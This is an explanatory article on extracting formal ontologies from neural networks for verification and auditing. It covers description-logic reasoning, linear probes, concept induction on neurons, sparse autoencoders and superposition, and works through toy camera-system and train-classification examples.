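# Extracting formal ontologies from neural networks for verification and auditing

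## Formal ontologies, neural networks and what an auditor wants to know

A formal ontology is a machine-readable description of a domain. It consists of a vocabulary, which names the domain's concepts and relations, and axioms, which are logical statements about how these fit together. People write ontologies by hand, and medicine and genetics have relied on large ones for decades. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody writes down the concepts it works with. Extracting a formal ontology from a neural network means using those numbers and the signals that flow through the network to work out which concepts it distinguishes and how they relate, and then expressing the result in logic.

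Extracting an ontology from a network makes the network's concepts easier to check. Once the concepts are written in logic, a program can search them for contradictions, and people can compare them with what experts in the field hold to be true. Extraction is often difficult because a network usually spreads each concept over many of its units, so the concept cannot be read from any single place. It is also difficult to express what the network has learned as axioms, because an axiom allows no exceptions and a regularity inside a trained network tends to hold only most of the time.

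### A vocabulary and its axioms

Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, defined an ontology in computer science as a particular vocabulary for describing some reality, together with explicit assumptions about what its words mean. The assumptions usually form a theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Concepts are predicates with one argument, such as Vehicle(x), which is true when x is a vehicle, and relations are predicates with two, such as hasPart(x, y). Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, applied this definition to neural networks, representing an ontology as a pair (V, A), where V contains the concepts and relations and A contains the assumptions.

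Here is a small ontology for a car's camera system. In it, ⊑ means "every … is a …" (logicians call this subsumption), ⊓ means "and", ∃hasPart.Siren means "has at least one part that is a siren", and ⊥ is the concept with no instances.

1. Ambulance ⊑ EmergencyVehicle
2. EmergencyVehicle ⊑ Vehicle
3. EmergencyVehicle ⊑ ∃hasPart.Siren
4. Vehicle ⊓ ∃hasPart.Siren ⊑ PriorityVehicle
5. Vehicle ⊓ Pedestrian ⊑ ⊥

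The five lines imply that every ambulance is a priority vehicle, though none of them states it. A reasoner (a program that derives what follows from an ontology and detects contradictions) can find this. Baader, Brandt and Lutz (2005), in *Pushing the EL Envelope*, gave a procedure that does so by filling in lists. The list for Ambulance starts with Ambulance itself. Axiom 1 adds EmergencyVehicle, and axiom 2 then adds Vehicle. Axiom 3 adds a hasPart link from Ambulance to Siren. The left side of axiom 4 is too complex for the procedure to use directly, so the program first introduces a name, say SirenBearer, for anything that has a siren, and splits the axiom in two: ∃hasPart.Siren ⊑ SirenBearer, and Vehicle ⊓ SirenBearer ⊑ PriorityVehicle. The first new axiom uses the link to Siren to add SirenBearer to the list. Since Vehicle is already there, the second adds PriorityVehicle.

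A contradiction arises if the camera system gives one object two labels in the same video frame, Ambulance(o17) and Pedestrian(o17). The object is a vehicle by axioms 1 and 2, but no vehicle is a pedestrian by axiom 5. The reasoner reports that the axioms and the two labels cannot all be true.

The two labels are a different sort of statement from the five axioms. Description logics, the family of logics in which people write most ontologies, keep the two sorts separate. *The DL-Lite Family and Relations* (2014) explains that general axioms go into a TBox ("terminological") and facts about individuals into an ABox ("assertional"). Guarino distinguished the ontology, which holds in every state of the world, from the rest of a knowledge base, which may change with the state. The separation affects what a reasoner reports. If somebody adds the axiom Ambulance ⊑ Pedestrian to the five, the result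 is still consistent, because all six axioms hold in a world without ambulances. The reasoner derives only that Ambulance is an empty concept, and a contradiction appears once a fact states that some individual is an ambulance.

The separation matters for neural networks in another way. Running a network on a picture yields facts about that picture, but never general axioms. An extraction method has to generalise to these from a finite number of cases or find them in the network's internal structure.

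### What one can state, and what reasoning costs

Ontology languages differ in what they can express, and reasoning is generally harder in a more expressive language. The table compares the main languages using the five axioms above.

| Language | What fits | Worst-case cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Axioms 1 and 2 | Following links in a graph |
| Horn rules | Axioms 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Linear time without variables; with variables, polynomial in the number of facts for a fixed set of rules |
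| EL | Axioms 1 to 4, and axiom 5 once ⊥ is available | Polynomial time |
| ALC (EL plus negation) | All five, as well as "or" and "not" | Exponential time |
| SROIQ | All of that, as well as counting and inverse relations | Doubly exponential time, even for an idealised machine that guesses correctly |

A taxonomy is the easiest structure to extract, but also the hardest to check for errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, the only error a program can detect in a taxonomy is a cycle, where A sits above B and B above A. A reasoner therefore can't detect the mistake if an extraction method classifies ambulances as pedestrians.

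Horn rules have the form "if A and B, then C", with at most one conclusion. Axiom 5 can be written as a rule with no conclusion. Axiom 3 does not fit the form, because it asserts that a siren exists without naming one. *Disjunctive Datalog with Existential Quantifiers* (2012) describes the lack of an obvious way to introduce unnamed individuals as a serious shortcoming of rule languages such as Datalog.

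EL is a small description logic built from "and" and "has a … that is a …", so axiom 3 is easy to write in it. Plain EL has no negation, so every set of EL axioms is consistent, as *Reasoning with Contextual Knowledge and Influence Diagrams* (2020) points out. An auditor who wants to catch contradictions therefore needs axioms like number 5. Baader and colleagues proved that reasoning still takes polynomial time after adding ⊥, which makes it possible to state that two concepts exclude each other. The procedure only adds entries to finite lists, so it stops after a manageable number of steps. EL is also expressive enough for much practical work. The medical terminology SNOMED uses it, and the Gene Ontology needs only one transitive relation in addition.

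Reasoning becomes harder when an ontology language allows "or". If we add that every emergency vehicle is an ambulance or a fire engine, the reasoner must consider both possibilities, and the combinations multiply with each such axiom. Baader and colleagues showed that a single axiom of this form is enough to make subsumption EXPTIME-complete, which means that no polynomial-time method can exist for it. Reasoning can be hard even in a small language. *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies* (2017) records that subsumption is NP-complete in two variants of DL-Lite, another family designed to be lightweight, so a polynomial-time method exists for them only if P = NP.

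SROIQ is the logic behind OWL 2 DL, a widely used version of the Web Ontology Language. In *Bound Your Models! How to Make OWL an ASP Modeling Language*, Gaggl, Rudolph and Schweizer (2015) report that reasoning in SROIQ is N2EXPTIME-complete in the worst case, but that people consider it usable in practice because the knowledge bases that trigger the worst case would be very artificial. This may not hold for ontologies extracted from a network, which could contain thousands of odd, overlapping axioms that no human author would write. Full first-order logic is more expressive than the description logics, but a reasoner for it may run forever if there is no contradiction, although it will eventually find any that exists.

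### Activations and concept directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's output for an input x is its activation, a vector h(x) with one entry per unit in the layer. Keser and colleagues describe how early layers in image networks encode colours and textures, while later layers encode shapes and objects. Transformer language models have one such vector at every layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

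To connect these vectors with an ontology one needs a way to get from h(x) to a statement like Siren(x). Much current work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) writes the assumption out as

h(x) = b + α₁(x)v₁ + α₂(x)v₂ + … + αₖ(x)vₖ

where b is a constant vector, the v's are nearly perpendicular directions of length one, and each coefficient α measures how strongly its direction is present for the input x. Given the direction v for a concept, one estimates the concept's presence by projecting the activation onto it, that is, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. In a toy layer with two units, let the siren direction be (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and an activation of (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2. If the threshold is 1, Siren(x) is true of the first picture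 and false of the second.

The threshold turns a matter of degree into a logical predicate. Someone has to choose it, and a different choice can change whether an extracted axiom is true.

This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it does not hold for everything. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version survives partly because it is so hard to refute. The survey also describes an experiment that shows how much depends on choosing the right concept. Researchers studied a network trained to continue games of Othello, using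 probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept from activations. The probes distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but when the researchers used "my disc" and "your disc" as the categories instead, accuracy reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. The same qualifications apply to an extracted ontology.

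In a distributed representation, each concept involves many units and each unit helps represent many concepts, whereas a local representation has one unit for each concept. Concept directions suit distributed representations because a direction can involve every unit in a layer. However, a layer may store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and the directions then interfere with one another.

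*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) observes that a distributed network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. It suggests that higher-level formalisms might capture only the coarse features of what such a network computes. Logical axioms are about as high-level as formalisms get, so anyone who extracts them from a network has to measure how coarse the resulting description is and whether it is detailed enough for a given audit.

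### Four questions for an auditor

Transparency, validation, verification and audit are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A system is transparent to the extent that people can inspect how it gets from input to output. Validation and verification are terms from software engineering. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes validation as making sure that a system gives the desired results accurately enough, and verification as checking its design and implementation against specified requirements. A manufacturer validates the camera system by driving it around cities and counting the ambulances it misses, and verifies it by showing, with a proof where possible, that it satisfies a stated property. An audit is a systematic examination of the system against stated claims or standards, with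 findings that others can check. It may draw on validation and verification, and it is easier when the system is transparent, though a transparent system can still fail.

Neural networks make verification awkward for a reason that has little to do with their size. Requirements for a camera system speak of ambulances and pedestrians, while the network's input is a grid of pixels, and nobody has a precise definition of "ambulance" in terms of pixels. Keser and colleagues make the same point about image processing in general, where the task hardly allows an exact specification of the input. An extracted ontology might supply the missing middle terms. An auditor can put at least four questions to a network with its help:

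1. **Which concepts does the network represent?** Perhaps there is a direction for sirens, or perhaps only one for a certain pattern of reflective paint.
2. **Do the relations between those concepts agree with a reference ontology**, meaning one that people wrote? Keser and colleagues give the example of a network that must tell frogs, cats, dogs and horses apart. It might group them by biology, with the frog apart from the mammals, or by the backgrounds against which people usually photograph them.
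3. **Do the network's outputs depend on the concepts?** A probe can read a concept from a layer even if nothing further on makes use of it. To find out, one has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.
4. **Does a stated property hold for every input in a defined set?** In symbols, with F for the network, X for the set and P for the property: for all x in X, P(F(x)). Tests on a sample can refute such a claim, but unless the sample covers all of X they cannot establish it.

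Answering one of these questions well leaves the others open. A network might contain a flawless biological hierarchy and still classify animals by the grass behind them. A proof needs no concepts if X is, say, every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. But the auditor would probably prefer X to be "all scenes with an ambulance in them", and defining that set requires a trustworthy concept of an ambulance.

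### Two senses of "ontology"

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, use "ontology" more loosely. They mean the objects, categories and actions a system uses to model the world, whether or not anybody has written them down. One way to make this more exact is to split the system into two functions, F(x) = R(O(x)), where O is the ontology, which sorts the raw input into categories, and R reasons over those categories to produce an output. Ontology identification is the search for O inside a trained network.

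Guarino dealt with a similar ambiguity in 1998. Philosophers used "ontology" to mean a system of categories that stays the same whatever language describes it, while computer scientists used it to mean an artefact expressed in a particular vocabulary. He kept the word for the artefact and called the system of categories a conceptualization. The alignment researchers' sense is close to his conceptualization, and a formal ontology is an attempt to write down a conceptualization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the computer scientist Tom Gruber's popular definition of an ontology as "a specification of a conceptualization".

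Guarino thought the specification could only be very indirect, because axioms rule out some readings of the vocabulary but don't narrow them to one. In the camera ontology, for example, all five axioms would still be true if Siren meant "loudspeaker" and PriorityVehicle meant "vehicle with a loudspeaker", assuming that every emergency vehicle carries a loudspeaker. Two networks with quite different categories could in principle yield the same axioms, so agreement with a reference ontology is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it looks.

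The looser sense has its own difficulty, because a trained network may not contain a point where sorting into categories ends and reasoning begins. Abstraction may continue through all the layers, or there may be several places to make the cut, each with a different O. A formal ontology requires only that some concepts be readable somewhere in the network, and that the relations between them hold often enough to be worth writing as axioms.

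## Locating concepts in a network's activations

An auditor can test whether a concept is readable somewhere in a network by collecting examples of it and training a probe to recognise them from the network's activations. This works only for concepts the auditor has thought of. Other methods start from the network and look for concepts in it, which someone then has to interpret.

### Training a probe

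Suppose the auditor wants to find sirens in the camera system's network. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a layer. A concept may be easy to read in one layer and hard to read in another, so it makes sense to try them all with a quick probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a model with 32 layers. The quick probe takes the average activation of the examples with the concept, subtracts the average of those without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The winning layer is the earliest one with the highest AUROC, which is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. The comparison uses training examples only, because picking the layer that does best on the test examples would make the test too easy.
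2. Collect labelled examples. If every siren in the collection is on a city street and every picture without a siren shows a field, the probe may learn to recognise streets. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) guards against this with hard negatives, prompts that stay close in meaning to the positive examples but leave the concept out. For sirens, these might be pictures of taxis with roof signs.
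3. Train the probe. Run the examples through the network, record each activation h(x), and fit a list of weights w and a number b so that p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b) comes close to 1 for pictures with a siren and close to 0 for the rest. The dot stands for the same calculation as in a projection, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a linear probe.
4. Set a threshold for p(x), above which the concept counts as present.
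5. Measure accuracy on held-out examples, which played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Pass the resulting labels to a reasoner as facts about individual pictures or objects.

In the toy layer with two units and the siren direction (0.6, 0.8), training might give w = (3, 4), which is the same direction made five times longer, and b = −5. A picture with activation (2, 1) then gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 5, and σ(5) is 0.993. A second picture with activation (−1, 0.5) gives −6, and σ(−6) is 0.002. Whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.9, the first picture counts as having a siren and the second does not. A third picture with activation (1, 0.7) gives 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so it counts as having a siren only if the threshold is 0.5.

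The choice of threshold changes the reasoner's conclusions. If another probe has detected a vehicle in the third picture, the lower threshold adds the fact that the vehicle has a siren, and the reasoner concludes from axiom 4 that it is a priority vehicle. With the higher threshold, the reasoner doesn't reach this conclusion. The auditor also has to decide what a low score means. Leaving the siren out of the facts leaves open whether there is one. Asserting that there is no siren exposes more contradictions, since an emergency vehicle without a siren violates axiom 3, but some of these contradictions will come from the probe's mistakes rather than the network's.

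A probe may score well on held-out examples because the activations already contain the concept in a form that is easy to read, or because the probe has learned to compute it from other information in them. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases by compressing the activations before training the probe, keeping only the directions along which they vary most. A probe on compressed activations has fewer weights, which limits how complicated a function it can learn. If its accuracy hardly drops, the concept was probably there already. A drop is harder to interpret, because a network could store a concept along a direction in which activations vary little. Another control is to train the same probe on activations from a network with random weights.

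### Trains, wagons and justifications

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, carried out the whole procedure, from activations to logical derivations. They trained three convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to recognise one type of train each (A, B or C) in simple drawings. Each network learned from 25,000 images and reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 others.

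The two researchers wrote the ontology themselves. In it, a passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, and a freight wagon contains shapes that are not circles. These are the main axioms for type B, where ≡ means "is the same as", ⊔ means "or", and ≥ 2 has.X means "has at least two parts that are X":

- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
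- (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain
- (≥ 2 has.LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊑ LongTrain

The networks were trained without this ontology, and their only training labels were the three types. If their activations represent anything like a freight wagon, the networks learned that concept without labels for it.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a separate "mapping network" for each concept. It takes all of the roughly 10,500 activations in the last part of the main network and outputs the probability that the concept is present. They tried two designs. One is a single neuron, which makes it a linear probe. The other has three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons and can detect concepts that do not lie along one direction. For each concept, they used 800 labelled images for training, 200 for choosing between the designs and 1,000 for testing.

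The researchers expected to be able to extract concepts that are relevant to a network's task, and they defined relevance logically. A concept C₁ is relevant to C₂ if some set of facts about x does not imply C₂(x) on its own, but does once C₁(x) is added, without creating a contradiction. For example, LongTrain is relevant to TypeB because a freight train that is also long must be of type B. The researchers tried to extract 11 concepts from each of the three networks, and the relevant ones usually gave the highest accuracy. Whether a train has an open-roofed car is irrelevant to all three types, and they could not extract this concept from any of the networks.

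LongTrain was an exception, since it was readable in the type C network despite being irrelevant to type C. Most type C trains in the data happened to be long, so the network had apparently picked up a bias. An auditor who finds a readable concept that is irrelevant under the ontology might want to check the training data.

Feeding 10,500 activations into every mapping network is wasteful and does not show where a concept is. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore wrote a search procedure called Input Reduce. It starts at the layer nearest the output and trains a mapping network on all of that layer's neurons. It then ranks the neurons by how much they contribute, drops the lowest 20% and trains again, recording the smallest set with the best accuracy so far. When several rounds bring no improvement, it moves one layer back and adds that layer's neurons to the best set. It stops when a whole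 layer brings no improvement. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible set.

The reduction procedure cut the inputs to about 5% on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. Across the four most readable relevant concepts for each network, accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 99.5% with all inputs and from 92.6% to 99.4% with the reduced ones. The number of neurons needed varied widely between concepts. EmptyTrain needed only two in the type A network, so its representation is nearly local, while "has a freight wagon" needed 2,374 in the type B network, where its representation is highly distributed.

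The researchers also checked whether the mapping networks' outputs depended on the relevant part of the image. They moved a grey square across each image and recorded how the output changed with the square's position. Covering the only passenger car lowered the passenger-car score. In a train with two long wagons, the long-wagon score fell only when the square partly covered both. The researchers made 1,200 maps of these changes from 100 images and, judging by eye, could make sense of 94% of them.

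A reasoner can use the extracted concepts to justify the network's output. A justification is a minimal set of axioms and facts that implies the output, so removing any one of them breaks the derivation. For one type B image, the mapping networks classified the train as a long train and a freight train, but not as a passenger train. The justification consists of the first two of these facts and the first two axioms in the list above. Because the train is long and carries freight, it is a long freight train, and therefore of type B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications for 1,000 images per network and counted a justification as correct if it used only correctly extracted concepts.

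| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These are good results for drawings with tidy definitions, but they could get worse because errors add up along a derivation. LongTrain and FreightTrain had accuracies of 97.0% and 94.9%. If both figures hold on the same images, both labels are guaranteed to be right for only about 92% of them. A justification that needed ten such labels would be much less reliable.

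The mapping networks extract the facts in a justification (the ABox) from the network's activations, but the researchers supplied the axioms (the TBox). The experiment did not test whether the network combines "long" and "freight" in the way the axioms do. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe the justifications as plausible accounts that may not match how the network reached its output.

*RevelioNN*, a later paper by Agafonov and Ponomarev, presents a software library that can train one mapping network for all concepts at once, which avoids searching every combination of layer and concept. The library also passes the probabilities to a reasoner that can handle them, and ranks the justifications by how much confidence they deserve. In the toy example, if the siren has probability 0.69 and the vehicle 0.95, and the two are independent, "priority vehicle" has probability of about 0.66. Independence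 is a strong assumption, since two probes that read the same layer may well make errors on the same pictures.

In the other project, the thesis *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies*, Patronilo (2025) points out that datasets rarely include labels for high-level concepts and that adding them takes a lot of work. Patronilo tests a network that doesn't need these labels, in which one part identifies concepts and another uses them to solve the task. But this is a new network, so the method is of little use to an auditor who has to examine an existing one.

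### Starting from a neuron

Another approach starts with a single neuron and searches for a concept that describes when that neuron is active. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) does this with concept induction, a technique from description logic. Given a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and an ontology, the program looks for a class expression, such as Footboard ⊓ Chain, that the ontology implies for every positive example and no negative one. If there isn't one, it returns the best approximations.

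Dalal and colleagues studied a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and street, with about 87% accuracy. They examined the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer. For each neuron, the positive examples were photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were those that activated it to at most 20%. The ontology was a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. People had already annotated the photographs with the objects in them, and a program linked each object to the class of the same name.

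The program ranks candidate expressions by coverage:

coverage(E) = (positives that E fits + negatives that E does not fit) / (all positives and negatives)

Fifty of the neurons responded to at least one image, and the best expression for each had a coverage of at least 0.96. These scores are high, but coverage is a lenient measure when negatives far outnumber positives. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, an expression that fits no image would score 0.98. Dalal and colleagues tested every label on new images instead of relying on coverage.

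Each label was tested on up to 200 images found by searching for it on Google Images. The first check used 80% of these images and confirmed a label if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. The other 20% were kept for a statistical test. Neuron 1, for example, had the label "cross_walk" with a coverage of 0.994. In the first check, 165 of 186 new crosswalk images (88.7%) activated it, compared with 28.9% of the images for other labels. In the statistical test, 43 of the remaining 47 crosswalk images activated it, with an average strength of 4.17, compared with 0.67 for other images.

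Only 20 of the 50 labels passed the first check. The label "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its new images activated the neuron. For 19 of the 20 labels that passed, Dalal and colleagues found that the neuron responded significantly more strongly to images of its own label than to other images. The exception was "building", whose neuron responded to 81% of building images and 73% of the others.

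Even a neuron with a confirmed label can be active for many images that don't show the labelled concept. The neuron for "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, was active for 95.5% of central reservation images, but also for 85.0% of other images. Counting it as active only above 40% of its maximum reduces the second figure to 19.7%. Combining neurons also reduces these false positives. Four neurons respond to skyscrapers, and all four were active together for 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of other images, whereas the three with the confirmed label were each active for more than half of the other images. Linear probes trained on all 64 neurons for the 69 concepts that the method had proposed reached an average accuracy of 91.5%, so the layer as a whole seems to represent these concepts better than its single neurons do.

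Dalal and colleagues repeated the labelling with two other tools. CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons with common English words using a model trained on images and text, gave 5 distinct confirmed labels. The language model GPT-4 gave 14, and concept induction gave 19. In a separate study, human judges found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than those from concept induction. But many of GPT-4's neuron labels were words like "Bathroom" and "Bedroom", which are the network's own output classes, and an ontology made of these would add little to the list of outputs. The labels from concept induction are more specific, and each already has a place in a hierarchy. That hierarchy comes from Wikipedia, though, so it isn't evidence of how the network relates the concepts.

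### Learning a dictionary without labels

A sparse autoencoder does not need labels or an ontology for its training. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary, while the first network stays as it is. It has two halves. With h for an activation, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives them as

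f(h) = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂ f(h) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first half, the encoder, turns h into a list f(h) that usually has far more entries than h. The second half, the decoder, uses that list to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary items, and each is a direction in activation space. ĥ is the sum of these items, each multiplied by its entry in f(h). This follows the linear representation hypothesis, but the directions now have to be found through training.

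Training minimises the sum of two terms, a reconstruction error and a penalty on the entries of f(h):

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

A small example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three items, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 2.0 times the third item, but it also equals 1.2 times the first item plus 1.6 times the second. Both combinations have zero reconstruction error, but the coefficients add up to 2.0 in the first combination and 2.8 in the second, so the penalty favours the one that uses a single item. If that item is the siren direction, the autoencoder has found the concept without being given a label for it.

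The penalty has a side effect. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note in their survey of 138 studies, it also shrinks the entries that ought to be there. With λ = 0.1, the cheapest value in the example is 1.95, because the small reconstruction error costs less than the penalty saves. Newer variants mostly differ in how they keep the number of active items low:

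- Gated autoencoders decide separately which items are active and how strongly.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each item and sets everything below it to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs get more items than others. After training, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains, a single threshold takes over.
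- Matryoshka autoencoders divide the dictionary into nested parts, for instance the first 100 items, the first 1,000 and all of them, and each part has to reconstruct the activations by itself. This pushes general concepts towards the front.

After training, an item is just a numbered direction. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes interpreting an item by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by changing the network's activations along its direction and observing the effect. A language model can examine those inputs and propose a label. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows a scoring method in which a language model is given examples of an item's activations and then predicts how strongly the item responds to other examples.

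Labels can easily go beyond the evidence for them. If ten texts that activate an item are all about ambulances, the item may still respond to hospitals too, or ignore ambulances in other contexts. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label based on selected activating examples as weak evidence. The label becomes more credible if it predicts the item's behaviour on new positive and negative examples, and more so if these include hard negatives and the label does not fit similar items equally well.

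*SAEBench* (2025) used eight measures to compare the dictionaries that sparse autoencoder variants learn from language models. At a typical 40 to 200 active items per input, Matryoshka autoencoders with BatchTopK did best on five measures, including several of how well a dictionary detects concepts and keeps them apart. They were worse than TopK and BatchTopK at reconstruction. The plain ReLU version was generally weak. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that many comparisons between variants differ in dictionary size and in how they measure success, so small differences probably mean little.

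Scores on a real network are hard to interpret because nobody knows the true list of concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead used artificial activations, generated from 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions. It trained autoencoders with 4,096 items each and compared those items with the true directions. Matryoshka autoencoders again found the best items, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Another variant, which picks its items one after another, reconstructed the activations well without learning the true directions. An auditor therefore cannot judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error alone. No variant had a perfect score, even though these activations follow the linear representation hypothesis by design, and real networks are unlikely to be easier.

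### Which method to use

A probe is the better starting point for a concept the auditor can name. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier findings that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple supervised probes, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) suggests why. It compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones that had extra training to match a list of known concepts. Both kinds reconstructed the activations well, but the ordinary ones' features matched the known concepts less closely, as one would expect, since their training doesn't use those concepts. A probe's labels also use the reference ontology's vocabulary, so a reasoner can work with them directly.

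This method needs labelled data for every concept, which soon becomes impractical with a large ontology. A dictionary can be trained without labels and used for many questions. Dictionaries are already available for some models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders. Someone still has to name the items in a dictionary and check the names, and even a well-supported name may not correspond to any term in the ontology. Concept induction is intermediate between these two methods. It chooses from two million classes instead of a short list, but it can only find concepts that somebody has annotated in the images.

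The best reason to use a dictionary is that it may contain something the auditor did not expect. Suppose the camera network recognises ambulances by their reflective paint. A siren probe could score well on held-out pictures because most vehicles with sirens have such paint, and the auditor would have no reason to train a probe for paint. A dictionary might have an item that is active for ambulances, police cars and road-maintenance vans. If the auditor noticed the vans, which have the paint but no sirens, they could add them to the siren probe's negative examples and check whether its accuracy falls.

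## When a concept is spread over many units

Probes and sparse autoencoders both tie a concept to a direction in activation space. If these directions were all perpendicular, a probe could read each concept without interference from the others. But a layer with 768 units can have only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a network that processes street scenes or English text must represent far more than 768 concepts.

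### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition avoids this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. As a result, projecting an activation onto one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other concept present.

The smallest useful example has three concepts in a layer with two units. Their directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart: Vehicle at (1, 0), Ambulance at (−0.5, 0.87) and Tree at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose every concept has strength 1 when present, and the threshold is 0.6. The projection of any direction onto another is −0.5, so each concept that is present lowers the scores of the other two by 0.5. An ambulance is also a vehicle, so it adds both directions to the activation.

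| In the picture | Activation | Vehicle score | Ambulance score | Tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tree | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Car and tree | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ambulance | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Ambulance and tree | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty road | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car or a tree on its own is classified correctly. When a car stands next to a tree, each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the threshold misses both. The ambulance score never exceeds 0.5, because every ambulance is also a vehicle, so an extraction method would find no ambulances. Even the axiom Ambulance ⊑ Tree would then pass a check against the data, because there would be no ambulances to contradict it.

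A threshold of 0.4 would correct most of the errors in the table. No threshold can distinguish an ambulance beside a tree from an empty road, because the three directions cancel and leave the same activation in both cases. A more complicated probe would fail too, because the layer no longer contains the difference.

Training can still favour such an arrangement if the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose three unrelated concepts each occur in 1% of pictures. A layer that leaves out one concept is wrong about it in 1% of pictures, while a layer that fits in all three can make errors only when at least two occur together, which happens in about 0.03% of pictures. The negative scores for absent concepts do no harm if the next step is a ReLU, which sets them to zero. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes small models that go further and arrange five features as a pentagon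 in two dimensions. Such an arrangement would suit Vehicle and Ambulance poorly because they occur together so often, and a well-trained network would probably represent them in a better way.

Interference is much weaker in a large layer. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a projection of about 0.04 onto each other, positive or negative. If 20 other concepts are present at strength 1, their combined interference is typically around 0.16. A threshold of 0.6 then misses a concept that is present about 0.7% of the time, and reports one that is absent about once in 10,000 cases. With 16,384 concepts, the number in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations, this produces one or two false concepts for every input. These false reports will soon create apparent exceptions to an axiom that two concepts exclude each other. Real networks may do better than this estimate,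 because training can arrange the directions so that they interfere less than random ones.

### Units that serve several concepts

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If an auditor labels this neuron CarFront and adds the axiom that every car front is part of a vehicle, the ontology will imply that cat faces are parts of vehicles too. CatFace ⊔ CarFront would be a more accurate label, but no reference ontology contains such a class, and the "or" makes automated reasoning harder.

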